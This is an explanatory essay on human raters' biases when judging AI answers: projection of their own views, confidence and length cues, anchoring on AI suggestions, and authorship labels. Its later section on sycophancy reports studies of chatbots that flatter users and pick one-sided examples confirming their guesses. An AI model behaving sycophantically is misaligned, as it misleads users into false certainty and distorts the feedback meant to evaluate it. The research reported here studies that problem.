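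The effect was weaker on some topics. Eighty students described themselves on 34 items and estimated how many college students were like them. On 32 of these items, students who put themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did, but only 11 of the differences were significant at the 1% level. The differences were large for political expectations, such as whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, and negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis. This may be because students can see who plays tennis but have to guess what other people expect to happen in world politics.

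*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that the effect tends to be larger on questions that leave more room for interpretation. "Which answer is better?" is a very open question. A rater who takes "better" to mean "more accurate" may assume everyone else does too, and so mispredict their choices even if she knows exactly how they would judge accuracy.

### When one's own view is evidence

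Ross and colleagues treated the gap between the two groups as a bias. If signers and refusers give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one group must be wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that people can be wrong without reasoning badly, because each person's own choice is evidence of what others would choose, and the two groups had chosen differently. Dawes (1999) complained that even some psychology professors miss this. He argued that one can infer how common something is from a single case, and that psychologists have called this inference a false consensus effect when the case is oneself.

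The size of the justified gap follows from Bayes's rule. Let s be the share of raters who would choose B, and suppose that our rater has no idea what it is, so that she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She then finds that she prefers B herself. A randomly chosen rater picks B with probability s, so her own choice makes high values of s more likely, and she should weight each value by s:

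expected share = ∫ s · s ds / ∫ s ds = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

If she had chosen A, the same reasoning would have given 1/3 for B. So two raters who choose differently will give estimates 33 points apart, even if both reason perfectly and do not care whether others agree with them.

The gap shrinks as raters learn what other people chose. If k out of n known labels favour B, including the rater's own, she should expect a share of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of people to favour B. Suppose she has seen 20 other labels and 12 favour B. If she chose B too, then k is 13 and n is 21, and she should expect 14/23, or 61%. If she chose A, she should expect 13/23, or 57%. The difference is 1/23, about 4 percentage points, whatever the 20 others chose.

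| Other people's labels seen | Justified gap between raters who chose B and raters who chose A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, or 33 points |
| 1 | 1/4, or 25 points |
| 3 | 1/6, or 17 points |
| 20 | 1/23, or 4 points |

By this standard, the 17-point gap in the Stanford stories is about right for students who knew as much about their peers' choices as they would have learned from three people's answers. The 29-point gap over the sandwich boards would be about right for students who knew almost nothing. Stanford students presumably knew a good deal about each other, but maybe not about who would agree to walk around wearing a board that said "Repent". We can't tell from the original experiments whether the students projected too much, because nobody measured what they knew.

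Dawes's arithmetic rests on two assumptions that may fail for raters. The first is that the rater is a random draw from the group she is predicting, which is false if she is a nurse forecasting crowd workers' votes. The second is that she starts with no idea how the group will split. An experienced rater who knows that most people like friendly answers should give her own reaction to B less weight.

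### Testing for a consensus effect that is truly false

In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) used a test that separates justified from excessive projection. The test needs many items and the true share of people who agree with each. For each item, the researcher subtracts the true share from a participant's estimate of it to get the participant's error, then correlates these errors with the participant's own answers across items. If participants rely on their own views only as far as those views are informative, their errors should be unrelated to their answers. A positive correlation means that a participant overestimates how many people share their views.

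Their worked example, adapted here to AI outputs, has four answers that 70%, 70%, 30% and 30% of raters would accept. One rater accepts the first three and rejects the last. If she predicts acceptance rates of 80%, 80%, 80% and 20%, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points. These errors correlate with her own verdicts at 0.66, so she projects too much. If she predicts 60%, 60%, 60% and 40%, her errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10 points. The correlation is then −0.17, so she projects too little, even though she still expects most raters to agree with her on every answer.

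Krueger and Clement gave 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry". The students said whether they agreed with each statement, and later estimated what percentage of people in general would agree. The test's manual supplied the true percentages. On all 40 statements, students who agreed gave higher average estimates than those who disagreed. The average correlation between a student's errors and their own answers was 0.16, which is small but significantly above zero. The correlation was no lower among students who had read a warning about the bias, saw the true percentage after each estimate, or did both.

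The same data also support Dawes. The students' estimates were barely accurate, with an average correlation of 0.07 between estimated and true percentages. The correlation fell to 0.01 after Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, so without projection the students would have known almost nothing about which statements were popular.

Part of the excess may arise because the students were predicting the answers of adults in general, and Brown undergraduates aren't typical adults. Given how much the true percentages varied, a randomly chosen adult's answers should correlate with those percentages at about 0.32, but the students' answers correlated at only 0.18. Their own views were therefore worse evidence than Dawes's rule assumes, and they don't seem to have allowed for that. Raters face the same difficulty if a developer asks them what its users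 would prefer.

In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined learning that one participant had agreed, then three, then 20, with no refusals. At first, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates 20 points higher than those who would not, which is less than the 33 points Dawes allows. After 20 unanimous answers, the gap was still 15 points, when it should have been between 4 and 5.

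The gap stayed wide because the students paid too little attention to other people's answers. After hearing that all 20 participants had agreed, students who would have refused still put the overall rate of agreement at only 52%. People underuse small samples even when they have no opinion of their own. Krueger and Clement asked 97 other students to imagine drawing chips from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue. One blue chip should raise the expected share of blue from 50% to 67%, but three-quarters of the students stayed at 50%. After 20 blue chips, their average estimate was 84%, when the correct answer is 95%. They still did better with chips than the first group did with people, and they had no view of their own that could get in the way.

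A third experiment compared how much students' own answers and a stranger's answer influenced their estimates of how many people agreed with a statement. Ninety-seven students responded to "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and then saw the response of another student, supposedly drawn at random. A student's own agreement raised the estimate by 21 points, while the stranger's agreement raised it by less than 10, although the two answers were equally good evidence about the population. The students expected the stranger to overestimate how many people shared the stranger's view, but they barely adjusted their own estimates.

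These results don't establish that people's own views cause their estimates, since someone might agree with a statement because she thinks it is popular. In the sandwich-board experiment, 43% of students who first read about the unanimous participants said they would wear the sign, compared with 31% of those who decided first. The difference just missed statistical significance. Krueger and Clement take this as tentative evidence against conformity, but conformity could still explain some of the link between people's views and their estimates.

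A need to justify one's own choice seems a less likely cause of the false consensus effect. If this need were the cause, the effect should be stronger when people choose before they estimate how many others would choose the same. A 1985 meta-analysis found no evidence of this, according to FORRT's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect*.

### Money and information

People project their own knowledge onto others even when accurate guesses earn them a lot of money, so the effect isn't limited to unpaid students, who may not try very hard. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes Brian Mullen's analysis of a television game show in which contestants won money by guessing how many audience members knew the answer to a question. Contestants who knew the answer consistently guessed too high, and the error was larger when few people knew it. Dawes's rule would also produce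 this pattern, because anyone who treats a rare piece of knowledge as typical will overestimate how common it is. Mullen's data therefore don't show that the contestants reasoned badly with what they knew.

In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel paid participants for accurate estimates and showed them representative information about what others had chosen, and the false consensus effect disappeared. The effect survived among Krueger and Clement's students, who had information but no payment, and among Mullen's contestants, who had payment but no information. Removing the effect may require both payment and information, though the three settings differ in too many other ways to be sure. A labelling project could easily supply both by paying for accurate forecasts and showing raters a few of the labels already collected.

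### Predicting what an AI system will choose

Raters may also assume that an AI system judges as they do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) measured this with economic decisions in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies. Participants first made nine choices for themselves with tokens worth a tenth of a cent each, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, how much to bet on a gamble, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

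He and colleagues then told participants that an AI chatbot had faced the same problems on behalf of a human user, and showed them the exact instructions it had received. Participants predicted the chatbot's average choice in each problem and earned 100 tokens, or ten cents, for every prediction within 10% of the actual average. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants didn't know this. He and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and main measures on AsPredicted before collecting any data, under the title *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025).

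The analysis assumes that people form their predictions like this:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's actual choice − average human choice)

The number ρ measures *self-projection*, or how much a person expects the AI to share her preferences. At ρ = 0, her own choice does not influence her prediction. The number r measures how much of the difference between the AI's behaviour and ordinary human behaviour people anticipate. At r = 1 they anticipate all of it, and at r = 0 they expect the AI to behave like the average person. He et al. call a low r *anthropomorphic projection*.

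In the problem with 100 tokens and a stranger, participants gave away 27.3 tokens on average, while GPT-4o gave away 48.9, a departure of 21.7 before rounding. The estimates for this problem were ρ = 0.347 and r = 0.204. According to the model, a participant who gave away 50 tokens would make this prediction:

0.347 × 50 + 0.653 × 27.3 + 0.204 × 21.7 ≈ 40 tokens

A participant who gave nothing would predict about 22. Both participants are trying to predict the same number, and the generous one gets closer only because she happens to resemble GPT-4o.

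### How the experiment separates the two numbers

He and colleagues estimate r from averages. Generous and stingy participants cancel out across the whole group, so self-projection doesn't affect the average prediction. In the same problem, the average prediction was 31.7 tokens, which was 4.4 tokens from the human average in the direction of GPT-4o's choice. The human average and GPT-4o's choice were 21.7 tokens apart, so r was 0.20. It was no higher in any of the other eight problems, and the lowest value was 0.08. In the prisoner's dilemma, 57% of participants cooperated. Participants expected the chatbot to cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time.

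The published measure of r is flawed for one problem, a gamble with a 35% chance of tripling the bet. People bet 32 tokens and GPT-4o bet 12, but participants predicted that GPT-4o would bet 36, which is further from its actual bet than the human bet was. The measure uses absolute distances and can't be negative, so it gives 0.15 where the theoretical model's equation would give about −0.22. Correcting this would strengthen the conclusion that people expect the AI to behave much like humans, although a negative r doesn't fit the theoretical model.

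Low values of r are also partly due to GPT-4o's particular choices. He and colleagues compared the same predictions with the choices of three other models. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, gave the stranger 31 tokens, almost exactly what participants had predicted. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. Newer models could be closer to or further from what people expect.

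The estimate of ρ is the slope of a line fitted to participants' predictions of the AI's choices against their own choices, so it doesn't depend on what the AI actually chose. In the problem with the stranger, people who gave ten tokens more predicted, on average, that the chatbot would give about 3.5 tokens more. The slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the nine problems, and all were significant at the 1% level.

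Participants might have just re-entered the numbers they remembered from their own choices. To check, He and colleagues included a tenth problem, in which participants predicted how much of 200 tokens the chatbot would give away but never made that choice themselves. People who had been generous in the other giving problems still predicted a more generous chatbot. For each extra token out of 100 that they had given, they predicted on average that the chatbot would give 0.85 more tokens out of 200, or 0.42 more out of 100. Their willingness to gamble predicted their answers much less well, so participants seem to have projected their generosity in particular, rather than tending to enter high numbers in general.

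If anything, the slopes are too low, because a single choice is an imprecise measure of how generous a person is, and that imprecision flattens the fitted line. When He and colleagues corrected for this by using choices in related problems, the estimates in the gambling and giving problems rose from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55.

People projected both their own choice and the average human choice onto the AI. If their predictions had combined only their own choice with what they correctly knew about the AI, ρ and r would have added up to 1. The sums were between 0.28 and 0.60, so a good part of each prediction came from the average human choice.

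### Projection onto AI compared with projection onto people

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of other participants instead of the chatbot's. The table compares the slopes, which measure how strongly people's own choices predict their forecasts.

| Problem | Forecasting GPT-4o | Forecasting other people | AI slope divided by human slope |
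|---|---|---|---|
| Bet some of 100 tokens | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens | 0.44 | 0.36 | 1.24 |
| Name the sum that makes a longer wait worthwhile | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Give away some of 300 tokens | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 0.49 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
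| Cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

On average, the slope for the AI was 87% of the slope for people. The two groups took part eight months apart, with the second averaging 44 years old compared with 37 for the first, so small differences between the columns mean little. But people clearly project onto an AI system, and about as much as they do onto each other. This is surprising, and suggests that the participants didn't think of the chatbot as an outsider, because in earlier work that Krueger and Clement summarise, people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender but not onto groups they didn't belong to.

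However, participants were much better at predicting people than at predicting the chatbot. The second group expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens, and the true average was 20. So a similar amount of self-projection can go with very different accuracy, because people start with a roughly correct idea of the average human but not of GPT-4o.

Experience with AI made no clear difference. Participants who used AI tools at least two days a week had slopes lower by 0.06, which was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.16 from a typical slope of 0.4. Paying subscribers projected as much as everyone else. People who had used a text chatbot such as ChatGPT projected slightly more than those who hadn't, by 0.08. Frequent users were no more accurate either. These comparisons rely on what participants said about their habits, and asking a chatbot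 for recipes may teach people little about how it would split money with a stranger. (People also expect AI systems to struggle with whatever humans find difficult, which is a separate error about ability.)

### Why misjudging an AI's preferences can be costly

He and colleagues also work out how these errors would affect someone deciding whether to let an AI choose for her. If the AI chooses what suits the average person, its choice will be wrong for her by as much as her taste differs from the average. With ρ = 0.4, she expects only 60% of that error, so she delegates too often. People with very unusual tastes are less likely to make this mistake, because even the error they expect is too large for them to accept.

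With anthropomorphic projection, improving an AI can make its users worse off. Suppose a user who guesses without looking into a decision typically misses her ideal choice by 10 units, and an AI system misses it by 60. With r = 0.2, she expects the AI to miss by 12, so she doesn't use it. If the developer improves the AI so that it misses by 40, she expects a miss of 8 and hands over any decision that would take her much effort to work out herself. On those decisions, she ends up four times as far from her ideal choice as if she had guessed. These numbers are only an illustration, and the experiment didn't let anyone delegate a decision.

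### Does Dawes's defence cover an AI system?

He et al. call any ρ above zero a misperception. In their model, people already know how the average person chooses, so their own choice gives them no extra information. The real participants had to guess how the average person chooses, and their own choice was a sensible starting point.

Dawes's rule applies directly to the prisoner's dilemma, which has two options. Cooperators expected 22 points more cooperation from other people than defectors did, but the rule allows a gap of 33 points when people know nothing about others. The result therefore doesn't prove bias, even though the slope is highly significant.

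The giving problems look worse for the participants. When people choose amounts instead of saying yes or no, the justified weight on one's own choice, if beliefs and choices roughly follow a bell curve, is

weight = U² / (U² + S²)

where U is how uncertain one is about the average and S is how much individuals differ, both as standard deviations. When participants in the second group chose how much of 100 tokens to give away, S was 22.5. A weight of 0.55 would then require a U of about 25 tokens. That is nearly as uncertain as someone who thinks any average between 0 and 100 equally likely, and few people can seriously believe that the average person might give a stranger 90 tokens out of 100. Participants probably did project too much onto each other here, though nobody asked them how uncertain they were.

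How far a participant can reasonably project her own choices onto the chatbot depends on how closely she thinks its choices follow human ones. Companies train chatbots on human writing and human ratings, so it is reasonable to expect some resemblance. If she thinks the chatbot differs from the average person in some way she can't predict, her own choice is exactly as good a guide to the chatbot as to people, and Dawes's defence applies in full. Her choice is no guide to the chatbot if she thinks its choices are unrelated to how people choose. The participants' slopes were 87% as large for the chatbot as for people, as if they believed something close to the first. On this view, their main mistake was to think that the chatbot was like a person, and it was sensible, given that belief, to project their own choices onto it.

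That belief is hard to defend for a specific system. In the problem about sharing 100 tokens with a stranger, the four models gave 0, 31, 49 and 89 tokens, so even a participant who knew exactly how generous humans are could not have predicted how much a particular model would give.

An AI system is also much easier to observe than a population. A rater who has seen 20 other people's labels should still let her own label move her forecast by about 4 points, because people vary and she is one of them. If a system gives nearly the same answer every time, she can learn its behaviour from one or two examples, and after that her own view should have almost no effect on her forecast. Dawes's defence therefore stops applying soon after a rater first sees the system's answers. The participants had seen none of the chatbot's choices, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept projecting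 after seeing some. A follow-up could show half of the participants what the chatbot chose in several similar problems and compare the two groups' slopes. The same design would work with raters who predict which of two answers an AI system will prefer, with a few of its earlier verdicts in place of the token choices.

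## Raters' confidence that an AI answer is correct

Few raters know enough pharmacology to check what answers A and B say about ibuprofen. If a developer asks how likely each answer is to be correct, most will rely on signs such as how sure the answer sounds, how long it is and whether it fits what they already believed. Experiments have shown that several of these signs mislead people. It is much harder to show that people think an answer is more likely to be correct because they like it.

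In a *cue effect*, a feature of the answer changes the rater's stated probability because she treats it as evidence. She may believe, for example, that well-informed systems write long answers. In a *preference effect*, her probability changes because she likes the answer or wants its conclusion to be true. With the cue C added to the earlier notation, where E is her evidence and L her liking,

effect of length as a cue = r(E, long, L) − r(E, short, L)

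effect of preference = r(E, C, L) − r(E, C, 0)

An experiment on whether cues such as length affect a rater's confidence has to change the cue without changing how much the rater likes the answer. An experiment on preferences has to change how much the rater likes the answer without changing the cues. Both are difficult because warmth or length can make an answer more likeable and more convincing at once. But a developer needs to know which effect is at work, because telling raters that length is no guide to accuracy may help someone who trusts long answers but won't help someone who takes two drugs and hopes to be told they are safe together.

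### Confident wording

In an early study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to make some texts assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers also labelled 300 examples themselves as a reference, though they admit that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

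Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive texts. They also thought that the cautious texts contained more errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. (These comparisons leave out refusals to answer, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the instructions asked for caution.)

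The wording clearly changed people's judgements of fact, perhaps partly by making the texts more likeable. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts for overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the texts seemed. Nobody gave both kinds of rating, so the data can't show whether assertive texts seemed accurate because people liked them.

Hosking and colleagues also ran an attention check that comes closer to testing for a preference effect. Some texts answered a different request from the one shown, as if someone asking about back pain had received accurate advice on storing insulin. Crowdworkers were told to judge facts in absolute terms, so they should have marked these texts as irrelevant without finding more factual errors in them, but they reported more factual errors anyway. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators decide early that a response is bad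 and then expect it to contain errors.

That would be a reverse halo effect, in which disliking an answer makes raters judge it less factual. The mismatch made the text less useful but no less true, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the dislike. There are two other possible explanations, though. Some crowdworkers may have used "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question". Others may have reasoned that a system that had so badly misunderstood the request had probably got its facts wrong too.

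### Long explanations

Hosking and colleagues collected yes-or-no judgements, whereas Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked for probabilities. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 exam or trivia questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's probabilities with the models' own, which they calculated from internal outputs that chatbots don't normally display.

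One measure pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and counts how often the correct answer is assigned the higher probability of being correct. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked 75% to 78% of pairs correctly. People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked only 59% or 60% correctly, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' internal probabilities.

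People also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. A participant who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

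In a second experiment, the answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People gave higher probabilities to answers that sounded surer or had longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them judge. They got 54% of pairs right with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that is probably noise.

Most participants knew too little to judge the content. On the exam questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

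The length result is probably a cue effect. A participant has no reason to hope that two colliding carts end up with the same velocity, so wishful thinking about the conclusion is unlikely. She might still believe a full explanation because she enjoys it more than a bare answer, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't ask how much people liked the answers.

They found a remedy that works in either case, which was to keep only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with answers the model gave a low probability. For these responses, people's probability estimates were better calibrated and separated correct from incorrect answers better. However, the answers people chose for themselves were no more accurate, since people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

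*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested how the wording of a model's reply alone affects whether people rely on it. Bilingual speakers saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the first words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They never saw the answer, so their opinion of it couldn't affect their choice, and any difference in reliance between wordings is due almost entirely to the wording.

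People relied heavily on answers that opened confidently in all the languages tested. They relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, even though the same people answered in both languages. This may be sensible, because Japanese speakers hedge more. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were weak.

Whether people relied too much on confident openings depends on the model. When GPT-4o used its most confident expressions, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. Accepting those answers may be reasonable if a mistake does little harm and checking takes effort. A small Llama model was wrong in 49% of its confident answers across the five languages, but someone judging by tone alone would have trusted it as much as GPT-4o.

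### What people find hard

Raters may also judge whether an answer is correct by how hard the question seems. A layperson may think an AI system is likely to get questions about drug interactions wrong because the topic is hard, but trust it with simple arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, and did no worse on the problems that people found hard.

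Participants earned money for accurate predictions. Among them, 911 predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a problem, and 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person would. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of people who had failed a problem, predictions fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate predictions for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen. Participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on another problem. Their confidence in it fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

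Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. Humans did better on the easy problems, by 78% to 66%, and the AI system did better on the hard ones, by 66% to 23%, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI system. When the AI system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of people ended up splitting the work this way, while 34% gave it every problem. When it appeared as an anonymous "black box", 73% split the work and 15% gave it every problem.

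Dreyfuss and Raux think that the black box made people less inclined to judge the AI system by human standards. People may also have liked it less than an assistant with a name, so the experiment doesn't rule out a preference effect.

The same habit can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some mistakes by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, a more reasonable mistake would be to explain where in the car to install a seat, and a more absurd one would be to recommend baby food. Parents who saw the more absurd mistakes lost more trust in Dewey, although other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the more absurd mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable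 ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux also describe a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, who found that people generalise from an AI system's performance in mathematics to physics but not to literature. The resulting predictions could be inaccurate, especially for larger models.

Apart from the black-box comparison, these results look like cue effects. People used difficulty and absurdity as evidence about the AI because both are informative about other humans. They had no reason to want ChatGPT to fail at hard mathematics. Judging an AI system by these cues is also a different error from expecting it to share one's own choices.

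### Reviewing an AI system's suggestions

Many raters now see an AI system's label before giving their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, such suggestions raised the confidence of annotators who were sorting quotations from community conversations into themes. The share of GPT-4's labels that matched those chosen by a majority of five annotators also rose, from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen.

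Suggestions also made annotators seem more reliable. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and on 38% when the screen highlighted the suggested labels in advance. They agreed more because they had all seen the same suggestions, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would be misled.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* warns that developers will overrate a model if they test it against labels it helped to create. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted annotators and 0.79 against assisted ones. The themes being labelled had no answer key, so some of this difference may reflect real improvement by the annotators. But although assisted annotators were more confident, they failed checks of basic understanding, the only measure with known answers, about as often as unassisted annotators did.

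This was also a cue effect, because the experiment varied whether and how annotators saw the suggestions, and they had no evident reason to want one theme rather than another. They reported confidence in their own answers to the whole task rather than in any particular AI label.

Raters' feelings about AI could affect how readily they accept its suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each figure was either right or wrong. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor did.

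People took the attitude survey a week before the task, so the errors they found in the task can't have made them sceptical of AI. But the study didn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may simply be more careful people, so the link doesn't show that liking AI made anyone believe it. Effort also affected the results, since people corrected fewer errors when the form required them to enter the right value. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, so laziness may not be the full explanation, though the bonus may have been too small to matter.

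### Agreement and flattery

A *sycophantic* chatbot tends to agree with users and flatter them. Raters who think that agreeable answers are more accurate will reward sycophancy even when they are trying to reward accuracy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people think this. After short conversations, people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

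It is tempting to call this a preference effect, but people who don't care about the outcome would also trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that lisinopril and ibuprofen interact. She thinks that a chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, which is right 50% of the time. On average, she expects it to be right 70% of the time. If it says that the drugs interact, the probability that it is correct is

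0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%

If it says that they don't, the probability is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 37%

By the same reasoning, she should put the chance that the chatbot is good at 60% if it agrees with her and 34% if it doesn't. All of this follows from what she already believed, regardless of what she wants to be true.

People usually enjoy hearing that they are right, so an answer that agrees with them gives them both a reason to believe it and pleasure. To separate the two, a researcher needs people whose hopes and beliefs conflict, such as a patient who suspects that her two drugs interact but hopes they don't. If she finds an AI answer that says they don't interact more credible than does someone who shares her suspicion but has no preference, her hope has affected her judgement. None of the experiments on sycophancy appears to have made this comparison.

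Rathje and colleagues found that people became more extreme and more certain because the chatbots presented one-sided facts, but enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. This suggests that enjoyment did not cause the increase in certainty, since validation should then have made people more certain too.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that one-sided facts can mislead even a perfectly rational person. In its task, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers rising by two" and a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as an example. If only one in ten random sets of even numbers fits her narrower rule, she should consider the example ten times as likely under that rule as under the true one. If she started undecided between the two rules, a second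 such example would make her 99% sure of the wrong one. Her mistake is to assume that the examples are random, when the chatbot has picked them to fit her guess.

Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary GPT chatbot affected people in the same way as one told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it nearly five times as often.

People might correct for this if they noticed it, but most don't seem to notice. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any differences, most couldn't tell the two apart, even though many recalled chatbots in everyday life contradicting themselves in order to agree.

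In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave people sycophantic or more critical replies about disputes with others. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in one experiment participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants consistently rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and more trustworthy.

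When participants wrote about the experience, 7% of those who received sycophantic replies and 8% of those who received critical ones called the AI objective or something similar. So participants didn't clearly see the critical replies as fairer. But more than 90% didn't mention objectivity, and a question like whether someone should have invited her sister to a party has no answer that can be checked.

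More recent experiments suggest that people dislike being contradicted by a chatbot but don't rate it higher for extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.73 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one in trust, respect or satisfaction.

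The version that people trusted less was more reliable. Naveed and Fain tested all four versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up correct on 82% of questions, the ordinary one on 60% and the most sycophantic one on 9%. Without that pressure, all four did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

This doesn't show that participants mistook agreement for accuracy, because they never saw the factual questions and nobody asked them how accurate the chatbot was. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the chatbot expressed it.

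Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, from investing money to forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat or after chatting with one of the two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise arguments that supported the participant's leaning than arguments that didn't, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely.

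These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they appear to, because Cheng's participants compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared two levels of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already validate people about as much as people like.

The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident in their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. It improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so the added confidence had some basis. It also moved people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers in an accompanying survey had expected it to push them apart. A chatbot that favours the user's side can therefore still supply useful information, and a rater may have good reason to find it credible.

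### Beliefs about who wrote the text

People's beliefs about who wrote a text also affect how they judge it. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, showed 556 people pairs of short passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4. Both passages told the same story in the same style, such as a sonnet or Cockney slang, and participants chose the one that matched the style better. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without authorship labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped.

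The labels must have caused the 13.7-point difference between the two labelled groups, because Haverals and Martin assigned them at random and kept the passages the same. People may have preferred human writing, or they may have taken the label as a sign of quality, because it named Queneau, who invented these exercises and could sensibly be expected to be good at them. The bias remained when Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels such as "AI-authored", but they did this only with AI models as judges. The question was also about style rather than truth.

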